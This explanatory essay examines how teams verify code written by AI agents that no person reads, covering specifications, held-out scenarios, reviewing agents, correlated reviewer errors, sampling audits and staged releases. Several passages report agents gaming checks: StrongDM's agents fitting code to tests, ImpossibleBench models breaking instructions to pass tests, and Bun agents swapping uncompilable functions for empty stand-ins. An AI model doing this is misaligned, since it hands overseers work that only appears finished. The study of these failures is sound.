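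Abenhaïm gave the agent a long request in ordinary language, covering the problem, the result he wanted and details such as a stop button. After one exchange about scope, the agent wrote the specification and he skimmed it. In 14 further sessions, averaging 35 minutes each, the agent compared the specification with the source code and corrected it. It made about 85 corrections, a total that includes his estimate of five for each of the five sessions whose records he had lost. The number of files the change would affect grew from 110 to 160 as the agent found more dependencies. When the agent found nothing to correct in the fourteenth session, he froze the specification, which had reached 55 pages.

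The agent then wrote the code in less than two and a half hours, and Abenhaïm applied it without inspecting it. A separate session fixed the errors that the compiler and unit tests found. In 17 more cycles, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. He ran the application only after these corrections. It behaved as specified, and the existing tests, which covered the old behaviour, showed no regressions. The change touched 189 files, and the whole operation took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

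The 17 cycles of checking the code produced 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections. The falling count did not prove that the code was converging on the specification, since cycle 15 produced ten corrections after five cycles of only three or four each.

Abenhaïm stopped after two consecutive cycles without findings, a stricter but still inconclusive test. If one defect remained and each cycle had a 30% chance of finding it, two cycles would both miss it about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The real chance of missing the defect may be higher, because the same model made every check against the same document and could have overlooked the same thing each time. For the specification, he required only one clean cycle, and the cycle before it had led to eight corrections.

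He saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. This makes frequent faults unlikely, but a fault that occurs in one session out of fifty would be absent from all thirty more than half the time. Faults that depend on the exact timing of events, a central difficulty in this task, can easily be that rare.

This is one task with one operator, and nobody tried the task another way for comparison. Abenhaïm's company makes and distributes the agent, and the source code is closed, although he published the session logs and anyone can try the finished program. The agent also worked under about 250,000 characters of standing instructions built up from earlier failures, which another team would not have. The case is good evidence that an agent can sometimes complete a change too large for a human to realistically review, but it doesn't show how often such attempts would fail.

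### Who checks a specification written by an agent

Comparing a specification with existing code, as Abenhaïm's agent did, can reveal a forgotten file, but it can't show whether the specification describes what the person wanted. An agent could confirm that the refund specification fits the shop's code without asking whether the cap applies to each refund or to all of them together, a question that somebody who knows the business has to decide.

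Drafting a specification now takes little effort. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study at BMW in which a tool turned task descriptions into test scenarios in under five minutes, and practitioners said this often saved a full working day per feature. People then mainly check that the draft matches the intent, and a busy person can do this as superficially as they can review code.

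Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active public repositories for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. Agents drafted most specifications, and most interviewees who used specification tools, rather than built them, read the drafts only in part or passed the review to other agents. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments, though people may have discussed the files elsewhere.

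If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three. For example, if refunds are allowed "up to the order total" and the agent applies that limit to each refund separately, the criteria, code and tests will all contain the same mistake, and every check will pass. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else. Held-out scenarios that people write can also expose a misunderstanding shared by the specification, code and tests.

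Abdo and Brom studied a stricter arrangement, in which a reviewing agent checks each planning document against a fixed list of defects and a person then approves it before the next stage begins. In the four projects with surviving reports, the first reviews found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents. Six later reviews found blocking defects in documents that had changed since passing an earlier review. Abdo and Brom ran all the projects themselves, and five of the nine pieces of work were books or research rather than software. Even so, the counts suggest that an agent's first draft often needs correction and that a revised draft needs checking again.

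### How specifications go stale

A specification and its code can stop matching in two ways, which Agarwal and colleagues illustrate with a login session that should expire after 30 minutes. If the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes, the implementation has drifted from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the specification has decayed. An automatic comparison can detect the mismatch in either case, but a person who knows what the team now wants has to decide whether to correct the code or the specification.

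Ordinary working habits tend to leave specifications out of date. Most of the practitioners wrote specifications selectively, mainly for large new features, and skipped them for bug fixes and urgent repairs, though either can change behaviour that an older specification describes. Many specifications also contain details that soon go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to judge a sample of specifications and found implementation detail in 77.6% of them. Three-quarters of those named particular functions, files, library versions or similar items that can change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

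In the repositories, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. This doesn't prove neglect, because some tools write a new file for every change and keep the old ones as history. But an agent can mistake an old file for a current instruction. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents. Without a corrective instruction, the agents followed an outdated instruction file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of their choices. A coding agent may rebuild old behaviour from a stale document that would mostly confuse new colleagues in a conventional team.

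### Whether a complete specification is as hard to write as the program

Some programmers object that a complete specification is a program in another language, so writing one only moves the work. They argue that a document defining the program's behaviour for every possible input would contain all the same decisions about behaviour as the program, and that a machine could run it if it were precise enough.

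A requirement can be much shorter than the code that fulfils it. A program that sorts a list of numbers must return the same numbers in ascending order. That sentence fully determines the result, although programmers have invented many ways to produce it, some of them intricate. Similarly, a cap on refunds applies to any order, however the payment is programmed. A specification can also leave out details nobody cares about, such as the names of internal functions.

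But much business software has no such short description. A shop that gives refunds must decide how to handle gift cards, discounts, foreign currencies and expired cards. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues reported that in existing systems a specification can become larger than the code. One team described on Reddit found that specification-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) and took about twice as long as direct prompting, and the team could not prove that the code had improved.

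Abenhaïm's specification was 55 pages, which is long but still far shorter than the roughly 23,700 lines that the main change added. His procedure had no step in which he read the final version closely, so the specification could be much easier to read than the code and still only be skimmed.

Each of the two conditions missing from the refund function's specification took only one sentence to state, and someone with experience of payments would probably have asked about both. A team can write such knowledge down once and reuse it, as Dhuri did, but only for problems that somebody has already recognised.

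## Letting tests and other agents decide what is accepted

Code has to be checked against its specification, and a team that has stopped reading code leaves most of that checking to automatic tests and other agents. These checks help only if they can distinguish good software from bad, and if the agent writing the code can't pass them without doing the work.

### Why ordinary tests were not enough for StrongDM

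StrongDM's three-person AI team started in July 2025 with a ban on handwritten code. McCarthy, one of the three, recalls that the agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then began to take shortcuts. A function that always returns "true" passes any test that only checks for "true". Similarly, if a test of the shop's refund function uses a €60 refund on a €100 order, an agent could pass it by writing code that recognises those two amounts, but the function would fail on other orders.

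Programmers use the term "test gaming" for satisfying a check without achieving what its author wanted. An agent can tailor its code to the test or edit the test so that the code passes. It can do either without intending to deceive, because an agent that works until the tests pass will stop at the first version that passes, even if that version is useless to users.

StrongDM responded by judging the software with held-out scenarios, each of which follows a user through a whole task. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a Slack channel, get in once her manager approves, and lose access on the day she leaves. Agents write the software from the specification, and simulated users then act out the scenarios. A language model judges whether each result would satisfy a real user. If not, the agents go back to work on the software. Willison compares this to hiring an outside testing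 team, which is expensive but very effective.

The simulated users need services to work with, such as Slack, Jira and the login service Okta, but running thousands of trials an hour on the real ones would exceed their usage limits. So the team had agents build working copies, which it calls digital twins. As Willison understood it, the team gave the agents a service's full public documentation and had them write a program that behaved the same way. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, also required each one to work with popular software, written outside the team, that developers use to connect to the real service.

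StrongDM can also use the copies to simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service. But a copy built from documentation will reproduce any errors in the documentation. If the real service takes a minute to remove someone's access and the copy does it at once, a scenario about a dismissed employee will pass every time, even though a real employee would still have a minute to download files.

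Hiding the scenarios also becomes less effective as the team reuses them, because each failure report gives the agents some information about what the scenario requires. After enough rounds, the agents may have fitted the software to the scenarios almost as closely as they would have to visible tests. A team can limit this by withholding some scenarios until the end and writing new ones for the next version.

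### What a score of 94% leaves out

McCarthy's team replaced the usual pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably satisfy the user. It chose a fraction because much of its software contains AI agents, whose behaviour varies between runs. If 940 of 1,000 runs meet that standard, satisfaction is 94%.

That figure doesn't measure how bad the other 60 runs were. In one product, 60 users might have waited ten seconds too long for a page. In another, 60 former employees might have kept access to the payroll. Both products would score 94%, but the second should not go to customers.

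The score also doesn't show how the failures are distributed across scenarios. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios with 50 runs each. If every scenario fails three times, users will occasionally have to try again. If one scenario fails all 50 times and the other 19 fail ten times in total, one feature does not work at all.

A language model produces the verdicts, and it can be wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs were good. If the model accepted all of those and also 40% of the bad ones, it would count 940 good runs. To detect the error, the team would have to compare a sample of the model's verdicts with people's judgments.

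Grading failures by severity and blocking a release after any failure of the worst kind would solve part of the problem, but testing could still miss rare failures. If a fault leaves a former employee with access in three runs out of 1,000, a batch of 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of missing it.

McCarthy does not report defect rates or customer incidents, or compare the software with software that people reviewed. The team's website, StrongDM's *Factory*, describes its techniques and lists products, including an identity platform with single sign-on. According to the site, human effort is reserved for stating intent and for "systems-level correction". StrongDM has shown that a small team can build substantial software this way, but has not published enough for outsiders to judge how reliable the software is.

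McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison calculated that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer, and said the approach would interest him far less at that price.

### Passing the tests and deserving to be merged

Research on coding benchmarks supports StrongDM's distrust of visible tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. Leading models often did so. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated this behaviour, but it also made ordinary tasks harder, since agents also use test results to find their mistakes. Read-only access is a compromise that prevents tampering but still lets agents fit their code to the tests.

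Tests can also be incomplete even when agents don't game them. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real faults from open-source projects and checks their fixes with tests they have not seen. However, it had run only part of each project's test suite. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the full suites on fixes that the benchmark had accepted, and 7.8% failed.

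Even a complete test suite misses much of what a maintainer looks for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked maintainers of benchmark projects to judge fixes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistent judgments by also showing them human-written fixes that the projects had merged. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke something else, and others were too poorly written.

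Some of the half that maintainers refused may have been correct fixes, because a maintainer may refuse working code that will be hard to change later. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor would. But a team that accepts whatever passes its tests would have merged all of these fixes. It needs other checks for code quality, or it has to accept that quality will vary.

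### Bun and a test suite that already existed

StrongDM had to create its own oracles, but Jarred Sumner already had one when he moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun is a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In Zig, programmers must release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the team had written Bun's tests in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The agents could also compare each new file with the Zig original.

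Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then had it write a guide based on the discussion. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once. The port took 11 days in May 2026 and would have cost about $165,000 at the usual prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

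Early on, Sumner asked for code that would compile, and some agents replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these, just as a weak test accepts a function that always returns "true". He changed the reviewing agents' instructions so that they rejected such workarounds. Bun's test suite was much harder to pass without working code. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. By the time Sumner merged the port, every test passed on every platform. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks.

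Sumner read quite a lot during Bun's port, which is sometimes held up as an example of unread code. He went over the translation guide and the plan for managing memory, and watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running and that the reviewing agents were finding differences between the two versions. He also read much of the Rust alongside the Zig. The port added more than a million lines, so he cannot have read all of it closely, and most individual changes depended on the tests and the reviewing agents.

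The same approach has worked on other ports. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports that one group reproduced the behaviour of a compiler for the old business language COBOL in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. He stresses the value of good regression tests, which detect when something that used to work has stopped working. In such a project, developers can largely work out what the new program should do from the old one. But the online shop has no older program against which to check its cap on refunds.

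### Faults that surfaced after the port

By July 2026, the Bun team had counted 19 regressions from the port and fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the version for users. The developers' version still worked, so testing only that version would not have exposed the fault.

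Another regression occurred because an agent gave a setting a temporary value of 64, where the original had up to 2,048. A comment in the code described the value as a stand-in until a later phase. The change cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Two reviewing agents examined every line but either missed the change or let it through. A person who read the comment might well have asked when the value would be replaced.

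The port also fixed 128 bugs that were reproducible in the last Zig release, according to the same account. In one demonstration, Bun built the same project 2,000 times, and memory use levelled off at 609 MB instead of growing to 6,745 MB. These figures come from before the stable release, when fewer people had used the Rust version, and the bug count does not show how serious the bugs were.

The stable release, version 1.4, followed on 20 August. It combined the port with much other work, including fixes that brought the total since version 1.3 to more than 2,900 issues (Bun, 2026), so it is hard to tell whether the port caused later faults. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 list a regression from 1.4.0 that could make a program exit before its network connection opened, which broke a tool called testcontainers. The notes don't link this regression to the port. Version 1.4.1 introduced two new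 regressions. According to Bun's notes for 1.4.2, one of them stopped some programs from loading and could make others compute wrong values.

Bun also still had memory faults after the port from Zig to Rust. *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (kt3k, 2026), a digest of one day's changes in June, lists repairs to several core parts of Bun that could use memory after releasing it. It does not separate mistakes made in the port from those the agents copied from the Zig code. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" to switch off some of its protections, and about 4% of the new code was inside such blocks in July. Sumner expects the share to fall, though Bun will always need some unsafe code to work with libraries in other languages.

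Outsiders disagree about how well the Rust rewrite went. Prisma, which put the Rust version into production on its hosting service, found that it behaved better than the previous stable release under the conditions that mattered to the company, but said that the translated code still needed review and the unsafe parts needed auditing. The developer Tero Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complains of repeatedly missed release dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. He counted 15,800 commits in a month from the project's agent account, against 790 from Sumner. His figures show how far the project now depends on automation, but they do not measure defects.

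In October, the Bun team applied the lessons of the port to a program that checks types in TypeScript code. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the new program passes all 51,210 checks in the official test suite. Sumner considered that insufficient, so the team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the new program's error messages with the original's, down to the line and column. Official tests mostly cover situations that the test writers thought of, while broken projects produce combinations that nobody would think to test. The original program's output serves as the correct answer for each combination.

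### Agents that review other agents

Tests check behaviour that somebody anticipated. A reviewer can read the code and ask what might go wrong, and many teams now also use agents to do this.

On the Bun port, one agent wrote each change and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the diff but not the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one change they caught, the program called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory the library still needed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it could have crashed Bun. A reviewer who had read the author's explanation might have been more likely to accept it.

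Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company divides code review among up to seven agents, with separate ones for subjects such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, decides how serious the rest are and writes a single review, which can block a merge. Cloudflare does not regard the system as a replacement for human review.

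In the most extensive count of such reviews, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%) of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests in public repositories. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some changes receiving both kinds of review. The practice barely existed in early 2025 and grew more than a hundredfold within two quarters.

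AI products differ widely in how often they review their own changes. Among changes that received an AI review, Copilot took part in reviewing 95.7% of its own, while Claude Code took part in reviewing 0.5% of its own. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote 58% to 65% more comments on their own changes than on other changes. This is only weak evidence that they review their own work more strictly, because a small number of changes with very many comments caused most of the gap, and the changes may have differed in size and difficulty.

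Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not measure whether the comments were correct or how many defects the reviewers missed. They cite earlier work in which developers accepted only a minority of one reviewing agent's suggestions. They also could not tell which model each product used. Two products may have been running the same one, and reviewers that share a model may make the same mistakes.

### When two reviewers miss the same defect

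Suppose a reviewing agent misses 20% of defects and a team adds a second agent that also misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of defects (0.2 × 0.2) get past both agents, or 40 out of 1,000 instead of 200.

If the reviewers tend to miss the same things, more defects get through. Let p be the share that each one misses, and r the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same defects. The share that both miss is then

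p² + rp(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second adds the effect of overlap in the defects they miss. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, so 120 of 1,000 defects get through, three times as many as with independent reviewers. Once the first reviewer has missed a defect, the second misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%.

The second reviewer still helps, since 12% is better than 20%. But a team that multiplies the two error rates will badly overestimate its protection, especially if it adds a third and fourth agent on the same model.

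John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that even human programmers working separately do not make independent mistakes. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program side by side, hoping that different teams would make different errors. To test this, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran each on a million random inputs. Most versions almost never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence would predict, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

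Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The tasks did not include code review, so the 60% figure can't be used as r for a pair of reviewing agents. But the results suggest that using models from different companies would not reduce r to zero.

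Giving a reviewer only the diff prevents the author's explanation from persuading it to accept an error, but a reviewer running on the same model will still tend to overlook the same things. Abenhaïm's repeated checks of his code had the same limitation. Tests, compilers and comparison with an older program are less likely than a second copy of the model to miss the same errors, so they complement it better. Tests that the model wrote are an exception, since they can repeat its misunderstandings.

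Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment to measure the overlap in missed defects. Researchers would plant known defects in realistic pull requests, then compare how many get past reviewers that use the same model as the pull request's author, a related model or an independent one. A company could run a small version on its own code. It would need to record which defects each reviewer missed, because two reviewers with the same average detection rate may miss exactly the same defects or almost entirely different ones.

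### Robert Martin's case for constraints

The best-known advocate of accepting unread code is, surprisingly, Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, an influential book about making programs readable. In July 2026, he announced that he no longer read the code his agents wrote, which he said was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints" (quoted in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). These include tests of individual functions, scenarios in a structured plain-language format called Gherkin, and limits based on measures of code quality.

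He also uses mutation testing, which checks the tests. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code and runs the tests after each one. In the shop's refund function, it might change "no more than the order total" to "less than the order total". A test that refunds exactly €100 on a €100 order should now fail. If none fails, the suite has a gap. Mutation testing guards well against tests that pass whatever the code does, but it would not have revealed that the function ignores earlier refunds, because there was no line about earlier refunds for the tool to change.

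*AIs aren't good rule followers* (Walker, 2026) reproduces an April post in which Martin explained why he preferred tools to written instructions. He wrote that an agent gives a rule less priority the longer ago it received it. A tool that rejects the work applies the rule just as strictly every time.

According to Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026), Robert C. Martin compared reading agents' code to reading the output of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Hardly anyone inspects that output. But a compiler must preserve the behaviour that the source code determines, while a specification for an agent usually leaves much of the behaviour open. Two agents can therefore satisfy the same specification and write programs that treat a customer's second refund differently.

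Martin's post divided programmers. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) describes one camp that insists on reading every line and another that considers reading code a bad habit. Kindel, who has programmed since 1981, thinks Martin is right. Seemann first wanted to ask how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then remembered that reading had never guaranteed it. He adds that even programmers who write their tests first forget cases. He argues that an automated process only has to be better than the human one it replaces, but does not claim that any process is better yet.

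In August, Martin described directing his agents as hard, focused work that used all his engineering skills, even though he barely looked at the code. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes Martin's routine of running the program, then having one agent diagnose the problems, others fix them and audit the fixes, and another repair whatever the audit found. He judged the software by using it, which neither his tests nor his reviewing agents could do for him.

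Seemann reports that by October Martin had "walked back on his harness use", and warns that programmers' views of these tools can be out of date within months. Martin's retreat weakens the July post as a recommendation, because the constraints were his whole reason for trusting code he had not read. It does not settle the argument in favour of human review, since he could doubt the harness without going back to reading every line.

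Osmani (2026) takes a more limited position in *Agentic Code Quality*. He advises deciding separately for each kind of task, so he relies on constraints alone in some places and still reads the code in others.

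## Auditing outcomes after changes have been accepted

Some defective changes will get past any set of tests and reviewing agents, and a team that doesn't read its code needs another way to find out how many. It can audit the outcomes of a sample of merged changes, or audit the running software. These audits measure how well the whole process works. Unlike checks made before a change is accepted, they don't stop individual defects from entering the product, and they leave most of the defects in unsampled changes unfixed.

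### How many defects a sample finds

Suppose the online shop's agents produce 1,000 changes in a month, ten of which have a serious defect, and a careful reader notices 60% of such defects. If she reads all 1,000 changes before they merge, she stops six of the ten defects on average. If she reads a random 100 after they merge, her sample contains one defective change on average, so she finds 0.6 defects and more than nine stay in the product. At half an hour per change, reading all the changes takes 500 hours, about a month's work for three people, and reading the sample takes 50 hours.

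Let p be the share of changes with a serious defect, d the share of those defects that the reader notices, and n the number of changes she reads. Each reading turns up a defect with probability pd, so the chance of finding at least one defect in n readings is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

At p = 1% and d = 0.6, an audit of 100 changes has a 45% chance of finding at least one. The result depends heavily on the defect rate:

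| Share of changes with a serious defect | Chance that an audit of 100 finds any | Changes to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 45% | 498 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 4,992 |

A monthly audit of 100 changes will probably reveal a process that has gone badly wrong, but it can't distinguish a good process from a mediocre one. If the reader notices 60% of defects and finds exactly one, the estimated defect rate is 1.7% (one in 60), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 9%. This calculation requires a value for d, the share of defects the reader notices, which the team can estimate by planting faults.

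The sample has to be random. An auditor who picks the riskiest changes may find more defects, but she can't use the count to estimate the defect rate among the rest. She should also spread the sample over the whole month, because one misleading instruction could lead an agent to put the same fault into a dozen changes in an afternoon. If she read only Monday's changes, she would find the whole batch or none of it. But when she does find a fault, she can search the rest of the code for copies of it.

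### What a clean audit proves

At a 1% defect rate, more than half of such audits will find nothing. Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This bound is approximately the failure rate p at which n trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

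If a reader who catches every defect finds none in 300 changes, the defect rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. If the reader catches only 60% of defects, the 300 changes count as 180, and the limit rises to 3/180, or 1.7%. At that rate, a month of 1,000 changes could still contain 17 serious defects. By the same rule, Abenhaïm's thirty or so sessions without a bug rule out only faults that occur in more than about one session in ten.

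### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Manufacturers had to judge quality without checking every item long before software teams did. In acceptance sampling, inspectors test a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military first used the method on bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

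In an example from the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, an inspector checks 134 items from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. This plan accepts a lot with 1% defective items about 97% of the time, and a lot with 5% defective items about 8% of the time. Alternatively, she can check 88 items first, accepting the lot if at most one is defective and rejecting it if four or more are. If she finds two or three, she checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the two samples contain no more than four defective items in total. This second plan gives almost the same protection and requires checking fewer items on average.

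Both plans assume that the inspector recognises every defective item. If the shop used the 134-item plan with an inspector who notices 60% of defects, it would accept a month with 5% defective changes about 42% of the time instead of 8%. To bring that rate back down to 8%, it would have to inspect more changes or tolerate fewer findings.

A factory can return a rejected lot to its supplier, but a software team can't easily undo a month of merged changes, because later work builds on them. A closer equivalent is rectification, the textbook chapter's term for checking the entire lot after a sample fails and replacing every defective item. In one of the chapter's examples, the average share of defective items leaving inspection cannot exceed about 2.7%, however bad the incoming lots are, because worse lots are more likely to be checked in full. If an audit failed at the shop, someone would have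 to read the other 866 changes, which would take more than 400 hours.

NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality. It also quotes Harold Dodge, who helped popularise the method, on a broader system that inspects important characteristics more heavily and reduces inspection when results are good. A software team could similarly audit more changes after a bad month and fewer after several good ones.

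### Deming's objection to inspection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming advised managers to cease "dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to build quality into the product instead (Institute for Manufacturing, *Deming's 14 points*). By the time inspectors find a defect, the company has already paid to produce it, and they will miss others. This objection applies to reading every change as much as to auditing a sample.

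Deming also warned against treating past output as a guide to future output. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes enumerative studies, which count things in a particular set, from analytic studies, which guide action on the process that produced them. How many of last month's changes were defective is an enumerative question, and a reviewer who made no mistakes could answer it by reading them all. Whether next month's changes will be as good is an analytic question, and for Deming even a complete check of last week's product leaves such questions open. This matters for coding agents because a shop can change their process overnight by switching to a new model or rewriting their instructions, and its earlier clean audits then describe only the old process.

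Deming thought companies should still inspect in some cases. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one item and k2 the cost of correcting the problem when a defective item gets through. The cheapest policy is to inspect every item if the defect rate is above k1/k2 and none if it is below.

For example, if reading a change costs the shop €50 and an escaped defect costs €2,000, the break-even defect rate is 2.5%. If 1% of its changes are defective, the shop should read none of them. If an escaped defect instead costs €20,000, the break-even rate is 0.25%, and the shop should read them all. A reader who misses 40% of defects raises these rates to about 4.2% and 0.42%, but both decisions stay the same.

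The rule assumes a known, stable defect rate and a final test that catches every bad item before it leaves the company. Software teams rarely have either, but the rule still helps explain what sampling is for. Under its assumptions, reading a tenth of the changes is never the cheapest way to catch defects, but the team can use that sample to estimate the defect rate and detect shifts in it. SPC for Excel adds that even a company with a policy of no inspection must check enough items to know that the supplier's process is stable.

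### Releasing to a few customers first

A team can also learn about its software by watching how it behaves in use. In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users and watches the results before releasing it to more. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this share the canary and the rest the control. If the canary's error rate is too far above the control's, the release system pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts a person. If the rates are similar, the release proceeds.

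In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If a canary release sends it only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. The team must measure the canary and the control separately, because an overall error rate of 1% could be mistaken for normal variation. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. If the limits on these measures are too strict, good releases set off false alarms, and operators may start ignoring the system or switch it off.

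Canaries need time and traffic, which conflicts with the pace of coding agents. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time because overlapping canaries can confuse the measurements. The shop's 1,000 changes a month come to about 50 per working day. If each canary takes one hour of an eight-hour day, each release must bundle about six changes, and after a rollback the team must work out which of the six was at fault.

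Even a well-run canary can miss faults. Some appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour won't reveal them. If the canary and control share a database, a bad release can harm both, and comparing them may show little difference. Rare faults may not occur during the trial. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the canary handles 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%, and a single failure would be hard to notice.

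### Change failure rates and error budgets

Over longer periods, many teams track their change failure rate, the share of releases that lead to an outage, a rollback or an urgent repair. The rate leads to action only if the team has agreed on a limit, for example that agents may not merge their own work while the rate is above 10%. It can also mislead when output grows. If a team goes from 100 releases a month to 300 and 5% still fail, its customers experience 15 failures a month instead of five. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the revert rate fell slightly while the number of pull requests tripled, so the number of reverts must have risen considerably.

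An error budget limits the total number of failures instead. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a policy for an example game service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. When it exceeds the budget, the team halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must analyse the cause and give at least one repair top priority. The company's chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation.

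An error budget suits a team that doesn't read its code, because it applies to the whole process and nobody has to know in advance which change will fail. But a complete freeze on releases may be impractical. Google (2018) points out that if an outage uses up a month's budget in one day, releases would stop for a month. It recommends that teams at least slow releases drastically, so that engineers have time to fix the underlying causes. If the shop's agents kept working through a freeze that long, about 1,000 changes would be waiting when it ended, and somebody would have to decide what to do with them.

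### Harm that monitoring misses or rollback cannot undo

Canaries and error budgets work only for failures that a monitoring system can count. When the shop's faulty refund function pays a customer twice, it reports success both times. The error rate and response time stay normal, so nothing triggers a rollback or uses up the error budget. The customer is unlikely to complain, so the shop may discover the loss only when an accountant compares refunds with payments.

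A short trial also misses harm that develops slowly. A version with a memory leak that takes a week to crash a server will pass a one-hour canary. If a new version makes the shop's search results slightly worse, sales may decline over several months without anyone connecting the decline to that release.

In other cases, the team notices quickly but can't reverse the damage, so it has to protect against it before the release. A rollback doesn't bring back money the shop has sent, and restoring overwritten records requires a backup. If a change shows customers' addresses to strangers, a canary limits how many customers are affected, but the team can't retrieve copies that people have made. Google's estimate of how little harm a canary does measures only the service's availability and, according to a footnote, doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks.

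### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Even when a team can recognise every failure, it can't establish a very low failure rate by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows this for systems such as aircraft controls. It calculates the chance of at least one failure in n inputs as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on one input. Its example is a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies about 10 billion hours between failures on average. The expected wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years when testing a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

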